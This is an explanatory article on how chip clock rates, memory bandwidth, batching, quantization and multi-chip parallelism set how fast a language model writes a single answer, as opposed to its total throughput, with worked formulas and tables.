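# How computing hardware sets a language model's thinking speed, and when more of it makes one answer arrive sooner

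## Serial speed, parallel capacity and how a model writes an answer

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and producing one takes billions of multiplications and additions on specialised chips. How long a user waits depends on how fast those chips run, how many of them share the work, and how much of the work has to happen in a fixed order. A company that doubles its number of chips can serve about twice as many people, but each person does not necessarily get an answer sooner.

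In September 2022, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong posted *Are Speed Superintelligences Feasible for Modern ML Techniques?* (DragonGod, 2022). DragonGod had often met the suggestion that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could dominate people by thinking a thousand or a million times faster than they do, but doubted that current machine-learning methods could achieve such speeds. Would a trained model think K times faster on processors K times as fast? Would adding more processors have the same effect?

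The doubt rested on clock rates, which set the pace of a processor's steps. In 2002 Intel was selling a Pentium 4 that ran at 3 GHz, or three billion ticks a second. Ten years later the highest base rate on a production chip was 5.5 GHz, in an IBM mainframe processor, and hobbyists cooling their chips with liquid nitrogen had reached about 8.8 GHz. DragonGod did not expect production chips to pass 50 GHz even by 2062, so growth in computing power would keep coming from parallelism, and a future "GPT-30" would have little more serial speed than GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020.

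Lone Pine, the only user to post a formal answer, said yes to both questions but added that working faster need not mean solving harder problems or finding better solutions. On this view, intelligence is "embarrassingly parallel", a programmer's term for a job that splits into pieces that can run almost independently. A more careful commenter wrote that thoughts are more like whole passes through a neural network than like single processor operations. Engineers can spread such a pass over many GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models), but only until the overhead of communication between the chips cancels the gain. The same commenter guessed that ordinary improvements in hardware and software could still bring hundreds or thousands of passes per second.

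### The clock-rate plateau

DragonGod's figures are accurate. Sperling's *Are Processors Running Out Of Steam?* (2014) compared Intel's 3.6 GHz Pentium chips of 2004 with its i7 processors of ten years later, which ran at 3.5 GHz and could boost to 3.9 GHz. Heat limited further increases in speed. For decades, smaller transistors had let each generation of chips run about 40% faster on the same total power, but this stopped in the mid-2000s. Higher frequencies then required more power, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives this as the main reason the improvement slowed, since processors already used so much power that a further increase made doubtful economic sense. According to Berkeley Lab's *The MANYCORE Revolution*, the industry responded by doubling the number of cores (the separate processors on one chip) every 18 months.

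Serial speed can keep rising after clock speeds level off, even on ordinary processors. *A Look Back at Single Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) combines three generations of a standard benchmark and finds that mainstream chips became about 4.6 times faster at running a single sequence of instructions in the eight years from January 2004, or about 21% a year. The figure is approximate because the author drew the trend line by eye, but it is well above what faster clocks contributed. Growth was still much slower than in the previous eight years, when chips became 28 times faster.

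The chips that run language models have improved much faster than that, mostly by doing more in each clock cycle. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that across 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers. Each of the original ones could do 64 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle, and later versions handle larger blocks. These speeds are theoretical peaks, which a chip reaches only when it has enough independent arithmetic to keep all its units busy.

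The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI supercomputers have also grown, by a factor of 2.5 each year since 2019. It estimates that GPT-3's two-week training run would take under two hours on xAI's Colossus supercomputer, a speed-up of about 170 times. Training suits such a machine unusually well because the text already exists, so the chips can process all of its positions at once. GPT-3 would not write a single answer 170 times faster on Colossus, because of how a model produces text.

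### From prompt to answer

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which every layer then transforms. A layer multiplies the list by large matrices of learned values (the model's parameters) and mixes in information from earlier tokens, an operation called attention. Each layer works on the output of the one before it, so the layers have to run in order. One run through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one.

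*From Tokens to Layers* (2025) describes the writing of an answer as a series of such passes. In the first pass, called prefill, all the prompt's tokens move through the layers together, and the model produces the first token of the answer. Each later pass adds one more token, and these later passes together are called decode. The whole prompt exists before prefill starts, so the chips can work on its 1st and 900th words at the same time. But the 51st token of the answer depends on the 50th, so the chips can't start on it until the pass that produces the 50th has finished.

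Decode would be far slower if every pass had to reprocess all the text so far. Gschwind explains in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* that systems avoid this by storing the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, named for the "keys" and "values" that attention uses. Each pass then computes only the newest token and looks up the rest, but it still has to wait for the previous pass to finish.

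Engineers time prefill and decode separately because the two phases behave so differently. *VPP* (2026), a paper on speeding up prefill for long prompts, uses the two usual measures. Time to first token mostly reflects prefill, and inter-token latency is the gap between one token and the next during decode. An answer's serial speed is the rate at which its tokens arrive during decode, so an inter-token latency of 20 milliseconds gives the user 50 tokens per second.

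*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) timed a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it wrote 128-token answers to prompts of varying length. Writing the answer (decode) took longer than reading the prompt (prefill) until the prompt reached about 2,000 tokens. Around that point, the model read about 16 tokens in the time it took to write one.

Decode takes an even larger share of the time when the answer is long, and many current models lengthen their answers by writing a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate reasoning, before the reply that the user sees. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that this greatly increases the wait, since decode produces one token at a time and the reasoning tokens come before the visible ones. They also name diffusion models as an exception to generating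 one token at a time. These models produce all the tokens in one step and then refine them over several rounds.

### Serial speed against throughput

Suppose a system is writing 1,000 answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second. Its throughput, the total over all answers, is 50,000 tokens per second. Someone who sees only that figure could easily conclude that the model thinks a thousand times faster than it does. An answer of 1,000 tokens still takes 20 seconds. If the operator adds a second identical system, throughput doubles to 100,000 tokens per second, but the answer still takes 20 seconds.

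Throughput and serial speed can even move in opposite directions. Systems usually advance many answers together in one forward pass, and the number of answers in the group is the batch size. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026), a paper on how to charge for speed, models the timing with a short formula. For a prompt of x tokens, an answer of y tokens and a batch of size B,

prefill time = ax² + bx + c

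decode time = y · (d + eB + fBx)

where a to f are constants that depend on the model and the hardware. The squared term in prefill comes from attention, which compares the prompt's tokens with one another. In decode, d is the cost of loading the model's parameters from memory for each pass, and it stays nearly the same however many answers share the pass (up to the point where the arithmetic units are full). The term with both B and x is the cost of reading everyone's KV cache. The formula leaves out the answer's own tokens, which also pile up in the cache, so it fits best when prompts are long compared with answers.

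One pass takes d + eB + fBx seconds, so each answer advances at 1/(d + eB + fBx) tokens per second, and a larger batch can only slow it down. Total throughput is B times that rate. It rises steeply at first, as the fixed time d is spread over more answers, and then levels off towards 1/(e + fx). *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* reports the same pattern in measurements on three models: as batches grew, total tokens per second rose with diminishing returns, and the average decoding delay also rose. An operator can therefore use larger batches to sell more tokens, but every customer then waits a little longer for each one.

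### Work and depth

Computer scientists use two quantities, work and depth, to describe how much extra processors can speed up a computation. Work is the total number of operations. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, so the work is 7, and one person with a calculator needs seven steps. Four people can add the numbers in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two. This takes three steps, so the depth is 3. A fifth person wouldn't make it faster, because there are never more than four additions to do at once.

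If every operation takes one unit of time, then with N processors

time ≥ the larger of depth and work/N.

With two people the bound is 3.5, so the eight numbers take four steps. A good schedule usually comes close to the bound. If no processor sits idle while an operation is ready to run, the total is at most depth plus work/N, which is never more than twice the bound. Neither the bound nor this maximum includes the time needed to move numbers between processors.

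A model with 80 layers reads a 10,000-token prompt in one pass through those layers. To write a 1,000-token answer, it needs 1,000 passes, counting the prefill pass that yields the first token. That makes 80,000 layers run one after another, and adding chips doesn't change that count. Lone Pine argued on LessWrong that the clock limits how deep a network can be but not how wide. This is right for a single pass, because wider layers add work but hardly any depth, and extra processors can absorb that work. But an answer takes many passes in sequence, and each one adds to the depth.

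DragonGod was right that clock rates have stalled, but this doesn't mean GPT-30 could not be much faster than GPT-3, because present models run far slower than the clock rate allows. At 50 tokens per second, each pass takes 20 milliseconds, in which a 3 GHz processor ticks 60 million times. Far fewer operations than that have to follow one another. A layer consists of a few matrix multiplications with smaller steps between them, and a sum of several thousand terms takes only about a dozen rounds of pairwise addition. A rough count gives one or two hundred dependent operations per layer, so somewhere above 10,000 for all 80 layers. Even at several ticks per operation, these take only around a thousandth of the 20 milliseconds. Real chips can't get close to that limit, because they also have to fetch parameters from memory and exchange results with one another, but designers can still shorten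 a pass a great deal before the clock rate limits them.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl made an argument about parallel machines that now carries his name. Suppose that a fraction f of a job's running time divides perfectly among N processors, and that the rest does not divide at all. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N).

Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on one processor and f = 0.9. Ten processors cut the divisible 90 seconds to 9 but don't shorten the other 10, so the job takes 19 seconds, a speed-up of 5.3 times. A hundred processors cut the total to 10.9 seconds, and a thousand cut it to 10.09. The speed-up can't exceed 10 times, because the job always takes at least 10 seconds.

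DragonGod's two kinds of hardware give different results here. A single processor that is ten times as fast shortens the whole job, including the part that can't be divided, and finishes in 10 seconds. No number of ordinary processors can match that. A model would therefore run K times faster on processors that are K times as fast, provided that everything the processor waits for speeds up by the same factor. That condition matters in practice because decode is usually limited by memory bandwidth (the bytes per second that a chip can move from its memory to its arithmetic units) rather than by arithmetic.

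Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with bigger machines tend to take on bigger jobs. If ten processors spend 10% of their time on work that can't be divided and 90% on work shared among them, one processor would need 9.1 times as long to do the same work. Both calculations are correct, but Gustafson's applies to someone who wants a thousand documents summarised by tomorrow, while Amdahl's applies to someone waiting for a single answer.

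### Where extra processors can go

Additional processors can work on one question in three ways. First, they can share the arithmetic for a single token, because different chips can multiply different blocks of each layer's matrices at the same time (tensor parallelism). Second, they can work on several tokens of the same answer at once, if a method that needs less computation guesses the coming tokens and the large model then checks the guesses together, much as it processes a prompt. Third, they can generate several attempts at the question at the same time (parallel sampling).

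Splitting the work for each token across processors shortens each pass but doesn't change the number of passes. Guessing upcoming tokens reduces the number of passes when the guesses are good, though the work on bad guesses is wasted. Running separate attempts changes neither the number of passes per answer nor the time each pass takes, so the extra processors help only by providing more than one answer to choose from.

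## What limits speed on a single chip

A forward pass takes far longer than its chain of dependent operations requires, mostly because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters (weights) from memory. The H100, an Nvidia datacenter chip released in 2022, has 80 GB of memory in stacks beside the processor and can read it at 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second. The processor's own cache is much faster but holds only about 50 MB. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 GB, so each layer's weights push the previous layer's out of the cache. Every new token needs all the layers, so the chip has to read the full 70 GB again for each one.

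### One decode step

During decode, the chip works through the layers by running a series of small programs called kernels. One kernel reads a matrix of weights from memory and multiplies the newest token's numbers by it. Another computes attention using the stored results for all earlier tokens, which it reads from the KV cache. The chip launches the kernels one after another, each working on the previous one's output, through the last layer.

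Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the chip performs about two operations for every weight it reads. It can fetch the next weights while it multiplies by the current ones, which means that the slower of the two activities sets the pace. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time as

token time = max(bytes read / memory bandwidth, operations per token × batch size / arithmetic rate).

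Suppose an H100 is generating a single answer with the 70-billion-parameter model. For each token, reading the 70 GB of weights at 3.35 TB per second takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic comes to 140 billion operations, which take 0.07 milliseconds because the H100 can do almost 2 × 10¹⁵ per second at this precision. The chip can therefore generate at most about 48 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time.

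Doubling the chip's arithmetic rate would cut the time for its operations to 0.035 milliseconds, but each token would still take 21 milliseconds. Doubling the memory bandwidth, or storing each weight in half a byte instead of one, would cut the read time to 10.4 milliseconds and double the ceiling to 96 tokens per second. A real system would gain a little less, because the delays between kernels would stay the same.

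On some hardware the formula is quite accurate. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) applies it to Mistral 7B, a small open model, on an Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card. With two bytes per weight, the reads should take 14.1 milliseconds per token, and the author's program took 15.4. With one byte per weight, they should take 7.0 milliseconds, and the program took 7.8.

### Delays between kernels

Faster chips fall further short of the speed that their bandwidth allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips as they wrote one answer at a time. With Qwen-2.5-7B and a 2,048-token context, the L4, a small chip with a bandwidth of 300 GB per second, reached 81% of the speed that its bandwidth allows, while the H100 reached 27%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as fast, taking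 14.8 milliseconds per token compared with the L4's 62.3.

One cause is kernel launches, which faster memory doesn't speed up. According to *Fleet* (2026), a standard serving system makes almost 250 launches per token with a 36-layer model. Chen tested how much launches matter by using CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of launches once and then replays it. This made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times. Launches account for less than a third of the H100's shortfall, although Chen attributes the shortfall to them. Replaying them saved about 3 milliseconds per token, and the H100 had been running about 10 milliseconds above its minimum.

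Some of the remaining delay occurs between kernels. According to *ForgeMegakernel* (2026), the memory system has to finish with one kernel before the next can make progress, so the flow of weights would stop and restart hundreds of times per token even if launching kernels took no time. Programmers can avoid this by merging the whole pass into one large program, called a megakernel, that fetches upcoming weights before the current operation has finished. *FlashFormer* (2025) takes this approach and reached about 82% of an H100's bandwidth when generating a single answer, compared with 90% for a program that only copied data. Merging may not be essential, though. *Understanding GPU Megakernels* (2026) rebuilt two megakernels as separate kernels, and one version took 5.7% less time per step than the original while the other performed about the same.

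Small models lose the most to these delays. Llama 3 70B has about nine times as many weights as the 8B version but only 2.5 times as many layers, so the time spent reading weights grows much faster than the number of kernels. This may explain two findings that seem to conflict. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) cites tests from work on a one-billion-parameter model, in which vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, used at most half of the H100's bandwidth. *MegaOps* (2026) reports that vLLM uses bandwidth well on larger models, though its tests used chips with slower memory.

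### Chips that are K times as fast

A chip runs a model K times as fast if its arithmetic, memory bandwidth and fixed delays all improve by a factor of K, but new chips usually improve some of these more than others. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) compare Nvidia's A100 of 2020 with the B200, which came two generations later. Arithmetic became about seven times as fast, but memory bandwidth grew only about fourfold, so one chip can produce a single answer at most about four times as fast. This imbalance is older than language models. Ma and Patterson note that Nvidia's 64-bit arithmetic became 80 times as fast between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth grew 17-fold.

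Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth, so its speed limit for a single answer is also 43% higher. Patel and Singh calculate this limit for a range of chips by dividing memory bandwidth by the size of the weights. The last three columns are in tokens per second, for one answer at a time.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | 70B model, 16-bit weights | 70B model, 4-bit weights | 8B model, 4-bit weights |
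|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 24 | 96 | 838 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 34 | 137 | 1,200 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8.0 TB/s | 57 | 229 | 2,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 5.3 TB/s | 38 | 151 | 1,325 |
| Google TPU v7 | 7.37 TB/s | 53 | 211 | 1,843 |
| AWS Trainium2 | 2.9 TB/s | 21 | 83 | 725 |

The 70B model with 16-bit weights needs 140 GB, which doesn't fit on a single H100 or Trainium2, so those two entries are hypothetical. The last column is probably the least realistic, because 2,000 tokens per second allows only half a millisecond per token, and in Chen's test the launches alone took about 3 milliseconds per token on an H100. On a flagship phone, where bandwidth is only 0.077 TB per second, the same calculation gives the 8B model at most 19 tokens per second.

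These limits will rise with HBM4, the memory in Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Ma and Patterson list its speed as up to 2,048 GB per second for each stack, compared with 1,254 for the previous generation. Some other designs keep the weights in memory on the processor itself, which is far faster but holds much less.

### Fewer bits per weight

Engineers can also shorten the reads by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits to 4 raises every ceiling fourfold, about as much as the two chip generations from the A100 to the B200. Using fewer bits can make a model less accurate, but Patel and Singh report that GPTQ, a common method, reduces weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy.

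How much of the fourfold gain a user sees depends on the software, which has to unpack the compressed weights as it runs. Chen tried three 4-bit methods on the L4, which had taken 62.3 milliseconds per token with 16-bit weights. They took 59.4, 45.2 and 17.4 milliseconds, so the best was 3.6 times as fast as the 16-bit version. *LLM inference speed of light* gives a milder example from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The program used 82% of the RTX 4090's bandwidth with 16-bit weights but only 58% with weights of about 4.5 bits, so cutting the bytes by a factor of 3.6 made it about 2.6 times as fast.

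### Sharing each read among many answers

When an H100 generates one answer at a time, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Batching keeps them busier because each read of the weights serves every answer in the batch.

Suppose a small network consists of 16 matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, with two bytes per number, or about 0.5 GB in total. On an A100 that reads 1.5 TB per second, processing one input takes about 330 microseconds for memory reads and 1.6 microseconds for arithmetic. With 256 inputs at once, the reads take about 350 microseconds, since the inputs and outputs add little, and the arithmetic takes about 400, so the chip does 256 times as much work in about a fifth more time.

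The critical batch size is the point at which reads and arithmetic take equally long. Setting the two parts of the token-time formula equal gives

critical batch size = bytes per weight × arithmetic rate / (2 × memory bandwidth).

For an H100, the critical batch size is about 295, whatever the size of the model. It is the same for 8-bit and 16-bit weights, because 16-bit weights double both the reading time and the arithmetic time. In the 70-billion-parameter example, 295 answers could each advance at 48 tokens per second, for a total of about 14,000. With 590 answers, the arithmetic would take 42 milliseconds per pass, so each answer would slow to 24 tokens per second and the total would stay the same. Erdil argues that an operator does better to send the extra requests to another copy of the model. Below the critical size, making the batch smaller doesn't speed up any answer, so a user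 with the whole chip to themselves waits as long as one who shares it with 294 others.

This calculation ignores the KV cache, which users can't share unless their prompts begin with the same text. At one byte per number, a 70B model with the Llama 3 design stores about 164 KB in the cache for each token of context. The weights leave 10 GB free on the example's H100, enough for about 61,000 tokens, or about 200 for each of 295 users. Operators who want large batches therefore usually need more than one chip just for the memory.

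*How fast can an LLM go?* considers a more realistic case in which two H100s serve 64 users, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer. The caches add 16 GB to the 69 GB of weights, which lengthens each pass from 10.3 milliseconds to 12.8. This is still a best case because it assumes that the chips take no time to exchange data. Real systems in the InferenceMAX benchmarks mostly reached 20–50% of the maximum performance calculated this way.

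### Long contexts

The cache reduces speed much more when the context is long. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh put its size at 1.3 GB for 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for 128,000, with two bytes per number. On an H200 with one-byte weights, the longer context would raise the data read for each token from 70 GB with an empty cache to 113 GB. The maximum speed would fall from 69 tokens per second to about 43.

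How quickly the cache grows depends on the model's design. Each attention layer has many "heads", which compare tokens in different ways. In Llama 3, groups of heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the cache several times smaller. *LLM inference speed of light* examines a version of Command-R, Cohere's 35-billion-parameter model, that has no such sharing. At a context of 100,000 tokens, even with the cache and weights compressed, it would have to read 65 GB of cache and less than 20 GB of weights for every new token. Attention would take about three-quarters of the time.

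The tokens the model generates also increase the amount of data it has to read. In the H100 example, every 10,000 tokens in a chain of thought add 1.6 GB of reads and about half a millisecond to each token that follows.

Long prompts also delay the first token, but for a different reason. During prefill, all the prompt's tokens share one read of the weights, much as a batch of users does, so a prompt of more than about 295 tokens keeps an H100's arithmetic units busy. Faster arithmetic therefore shortens the wait for the first token but doesn't speed up the rest of a single answer. At full speed, one H100 would process a 1,024-token prompt with the 70B model in about 73 milliseconds, whereas writing 1,024 tokens would take it at least 21 seconds.

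The squared term in prefill time comes from attention and matters little for short prompts. *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates that attention makes up about 2% of the work for a 1,024-token prompt. By the same formula, attention would make up half of the work at about 53,000 tokens.

In 2026, Epoch AI looked for this squared term in commercial models. It sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to OpenAI and Anthropic models, with reasoning switched off, and measured the wait for the first token of each reply. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 10,000 extra tokens added 0.14 seconds to the wait at 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds at a million. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 10,000 extra tokens added 0.13 seconds at any length. At 850,000 tokens, the fitted curves give a wait of about 18 seconds for Sol and 11.5 for Sonnet.

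Epoch AI infers that full attention, in which each token attends to the whole context, plays a much smaller part in the Claude models. Many open models already replace most of their full-attention layers with less demanding kinds. The timings include queueing and network delays, but the difference between GPT-5.6 and Sonnet held under three statistical treatments of that noise. The evidence on Claude Opus 5 is weaker because its times, which also appeared to follow a straight line, varied too much to rule out a curve.

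OpenAI's later models differ from one another. Epoch AI found a clear curve for GPT-6 Astra, but the squared term for GPT-6.1 Sol was 59% smaller than for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol took a second longer than GPT-6 Sol to start responding to a prompt of 50,000 tokens, but 2.3 seconds less with a prompt of 850,000. None of these tests measured how fast the models write after the first token.

### Mixture-of-experts models

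A mixture-of-experts model reduces how much data the chip must read from memory by using only some of its weights for each token. Many of its layers contain several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For example, Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token, because the router picks two of the eight experts in each layer. At two bytes per weight, an H200 writing a single answer would read about 26 GB per token instead of 93 GB. That would limit it to 186 tokens per second, compared with 51 for an ordinary ("dense") model of the same total size.

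The saving shrinks as the batch grows, because different answers usually need different experts. Erdil estimates how fast this happens by assuming that tokens choose experts independently and that all experts are equally popular. If each token uses one in every s experts, a batch of b answers needs on average this fraction of them:

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

For Mixtral, s is 4. A single answer needs a quarter of the expert weights, but a batch of four needs 68% and a batch of eight needs 90%. With eight answers, the ceiling on the H200 falls to 57 tokens per second per answer, only slightly above the dense model's.

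Models with more experts keep their advantage at larger batch sizes. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses eight for each token, so s is 32. By the same formula, a batch of 32 answers needs about 64% of those experts, and a batch of 100 needs about 96%. These figures are approximate, partly because DeepSeek-V3 also has an expert that every token uses.

Even in large batches, a mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic because each token passes through only its own experts. This raises the critical batch size, above which arithmetic limits speed instead of memory bandwidth. On an H200, the critical batch size is about 206 for a dense model and about 750 for Mixtral. Mixtral's is higher because the chip reads all 46.7 billion weights but computes with only 12.9 billion of them for each token.

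## Splitting the work for one token across many chips

An H100 would take about 42 milliseconds per token to read the 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, even if they fit in its memory. Two chips that each hold half of every matrix can read their halves at the same time, in 21 milliseconds. This method is called tensor parallelism (a tensor is an array of numbers, such as a matrix).

The chips then have to communicate, because each one computes only part of a layer's result and none can start the next step until the parts are combined. Adding chips reduces the time spent reading but increases the time spent communicating, so at some point an extra chip makes the answer slower. The commenter on DragonGod's post expected such a limit but didn't say where it would be.

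### One matrix on four chips

Suppose a layer multiplies a list of 8,192 numbers by a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights. Each output is a weighted sum of all 8,192 inputs. An engineer with four chips can cut the matrix into a two-by-two grid of blocks and store one block on each chip. Chips A and B hold the weights for the first half of the outputs. A has the weights for the first 4,096 inputs, and B has those for the other 4,096. Chips C and D split the weights for the second half of the outputs in the same way.

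All four chips multiply at the same time. Each reads a quarter of the weights and does a quarter of the arithmetic, so this step takes a quarter of the time. But A now has only half of each sum and B has the other half, so they have to send each other their partial results and add them up. C and D do the same. Programmers call this exchange an all-reduce.

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) divides an all-reduce into two phases. In the first, reduce-scatter, each chip ends up with the finished totals for its share of the outputs. In the second, all-gather, the chips pass these shares around until every chip has all of them. If R chips form a ring and each sends data only to its neighbour, each phase takes R − 1 hops, so the whole all-reduce takes 2(R − 1).

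When a system writes a single answer, these exchanges carry very little data. In *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, needed 65 all-reduces of 8,192 bytes each for every new token. The links between H100s in one server carry up to 450 GB per second in each direction, so sending 8,192 bytes takes about 0.02 microseconds.

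Starting the exchange and passing the data along takes much longer, about a microsecond per hop at best. This synchronization delay is fixed, and links with more bandwidth don't reduce it. Erdil estimates that bandwidth matters more than delay only when the chips exchange over 10 MB at a time, which requires a batch of 500 or more answers per chip.

How engineers split the matrices determines how many times the chips must exchange results in each layer. If they split one matrix by its outputs and the next by its inputs, each chip already has the numbers it needs for the second multiplication, so the chips exchange results only once for every two matrices. That makes two exchanges per layer, one after attention and one after the feedforward block, the layer's other main part, which usually holds most of its weights.

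But with this method, each chip handles the same amount of data in an exchange no matter how many chips take part. Cutting the matrices both ways, as in the four-chip grid, requires more exchanges, but the time spent moving data falls with the square root of the number of chips. Pope and colleagues calculate that for typical models, the grid moves less data once there are more than 16 chips.

### Copies, pipelines and experts

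Data parallelism runs a complete copy of the model on each chip or group of chips and sends different requests to different copies. The copies don't need to communicate while generating text. Adding more of them raises throughput but not serial speed.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different set of layers. If a 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and runs on eight chips, the first chip holds layers 1 to 10, the second holds layers 11 to 20, and so on. Each chip needs to store only 17.5 GB of weights, so the model fits. But the token has to pass through the chips in order, because each chip's calculation needs the previous chip's result. Each chip spends 5.3 milliseconds reading its weights, so all eight take about 42 milliseconds, as long as a single chip would take if it had enough memory.

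While one chip works on the answer, the other seven are idle unless they have other answers to process. Engineers call these idle periods bubbles. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, estimate the idle share of the time as

(S − 1) / (W + S − 1)

where S is the number of stages and W is the number of pieces of work that pass through them. With eight stages and one answer, the chips are idle for 7/8 of the time. With 128 answers, they are idle for about 5% of it.

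Erdil argues that a pipeline is usually a worse version of data parallelism. To keep every stage busy, an operator has to cut the batch into at least as many pieces as there are stages. Separate copies of the model would divide the batch in the same way, without the communication between stages. The remaining reason to use a pipeline is to fit a large model into memory, and this matters only at low speeds. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. A system that writes more than about 41 tokens per second has less time than that for each token, so it couldn't read a full memory.

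NVIDIA compared the two methods by running Llama 3.1 405B on eight H200s. For one answer at a time, tensor parallelism reached 56 tokens per second and pipeline parallelism reached 10. The chips in a pipeline read their shares of the weights one after another, which takes 84 milliseconds per token at one byte per weight and limits the speed to 12 tokens per second. With tensor parallelism, all eight chips read at once, which raises the limit to 95, but they also need time to exchange results. When the system handled as many requests as its memory allowed, the pipeline produced more tokens per second in total, 764 compared with 506, because each chip communicated only with its neighbours.

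Mixture-of-experts models can also use expert parallelism, in which each chip holds whole experts instead of a slice of every matrix. In each layer, the system sends the token's numbers to the chips that hold the experts chosen for that token, which send back their results. A chip that holds none of those experts does no work for that token until the next layer.

This makes expert parallelism less effective for a single answer. Suppose eight chips each hold 32 of the 256 experts in a DeepSeek-V3 layer, and a token needs eight experts. If the router's choices are effectively random, about five of the chips will hold a chosen expert, and the busiest will usually have two or three to read. The layer can't finish until that chip does, so the eight chips read the chosen experts only about three times as fast as one chip would. Larger batches spread the work more evenly because different answers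 need different experts.

Expert parallelism has a large advantage in communication. A DeepSeek-V3 token goes to at most eight chips per layer for its routed experts, even if the system has hundreds. Erdil finds that adding chips beyond eight therefore hardly increases the data they exchange, and so assumes that operators will use as much expert parallelism as possible until they have more chips than experts. Expert parallelism works only for the feedforward blocks, because all the experts share the same attention weights.

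### Smaller blocks and faster passes

In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt worked out how fast a forward pass could be if exchanges between chips had no fixed delay, and Erdil starts from his result. Suppose each chip holds an m by m block of weights, at two bytes each, and processes b answers at once. It performs 2m²b operations and reads 2m² bytes of weights. For each answer it also receives m numbers and sends out m more, a total of 4mb bytes across all b answers.

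Dividing both m and b by k cuts the arithmetic by a factor of k³, but it cuts the reads and the network traffic by only k². If the arithmetic and the data movement took equally long before, the data movement now takes longer and determines how long the step takes. The step therefore takes 1/k² as long as before, and the chip's arithmetic units are busy for 1/k of the new step. The smaller blocks need k² times as many chips, and each batch has 1/k as many answers, so a token uses k times as much chip time.

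An operator could therefore generate each answer four times as fast by letting utilization fall to half, or 16 times as fast by letting it fall to a quarter. Without fixed delays, speed could keep increasing this way indefinitely.

But the fixed delays soon limit the gain. An H100 reads a block of 1,024 by 1,024 two-byte weights in 0.6 microseconds and a block of 512 by 512 in 0.16. The exchange that follows still takes about a microsecond per hop, and smaller blocks mean more chips and so more hops.

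### The best number of chips

Erdil's simplest model of many chips includes this delay but treats the network's bandwidth as unlimited. Let L be the number of layers, r the number of sequential exchanges in each layer, and h the delay per hop. The language model has P parameters of p bytes each, and each of the N chips reads memory at bandwidth B.

If engineers cut the matrices about equally in both directions, each all-reduce involves around √N chips and takes 2(√N − 1) hops in a ring. Each token needs Lr of these exchanges, so the time per token is

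t(N) = 2Lrh(√N − 1) + pP/(NB).

The first term is the time the chips spend on exchanges, and the second is the time each chip needs to read its share of the weights. The formula leaves out the time for arithmetic, which is no longer than the reading time if the batch is at or below the critical size.

As N increases, the first term rises and the second falls. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

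dt/dN = Lrh/√N − pP/(N²B) = 0.

Multiplying by N² and rearranging gives N^(3/2) = pP/(LrhB), so the best number of chips is

N* = (pP/(LrhB))^(2/3).

For Llama 3 70B, L is 80. Erdil sets r at 4, for two matrix multiplications in attention and two in the feedforward block, and h at 1 microsecond, about the best Nvidia's standard communication software can do. Lrh is therefore 0.32 milliseconds. One H100 would need 42.4 milliseconds to read the 16-bit weights at Erdil's rounded bandwidth of 3.3 TB per second. The ratio of the two times, pP/(LrhB), is about 133, so N* is about 26.

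| H100s | Exchanges | Reading weights | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 104 | 5.9 ms | 0.4 ms | 6.3 ms | 159 |

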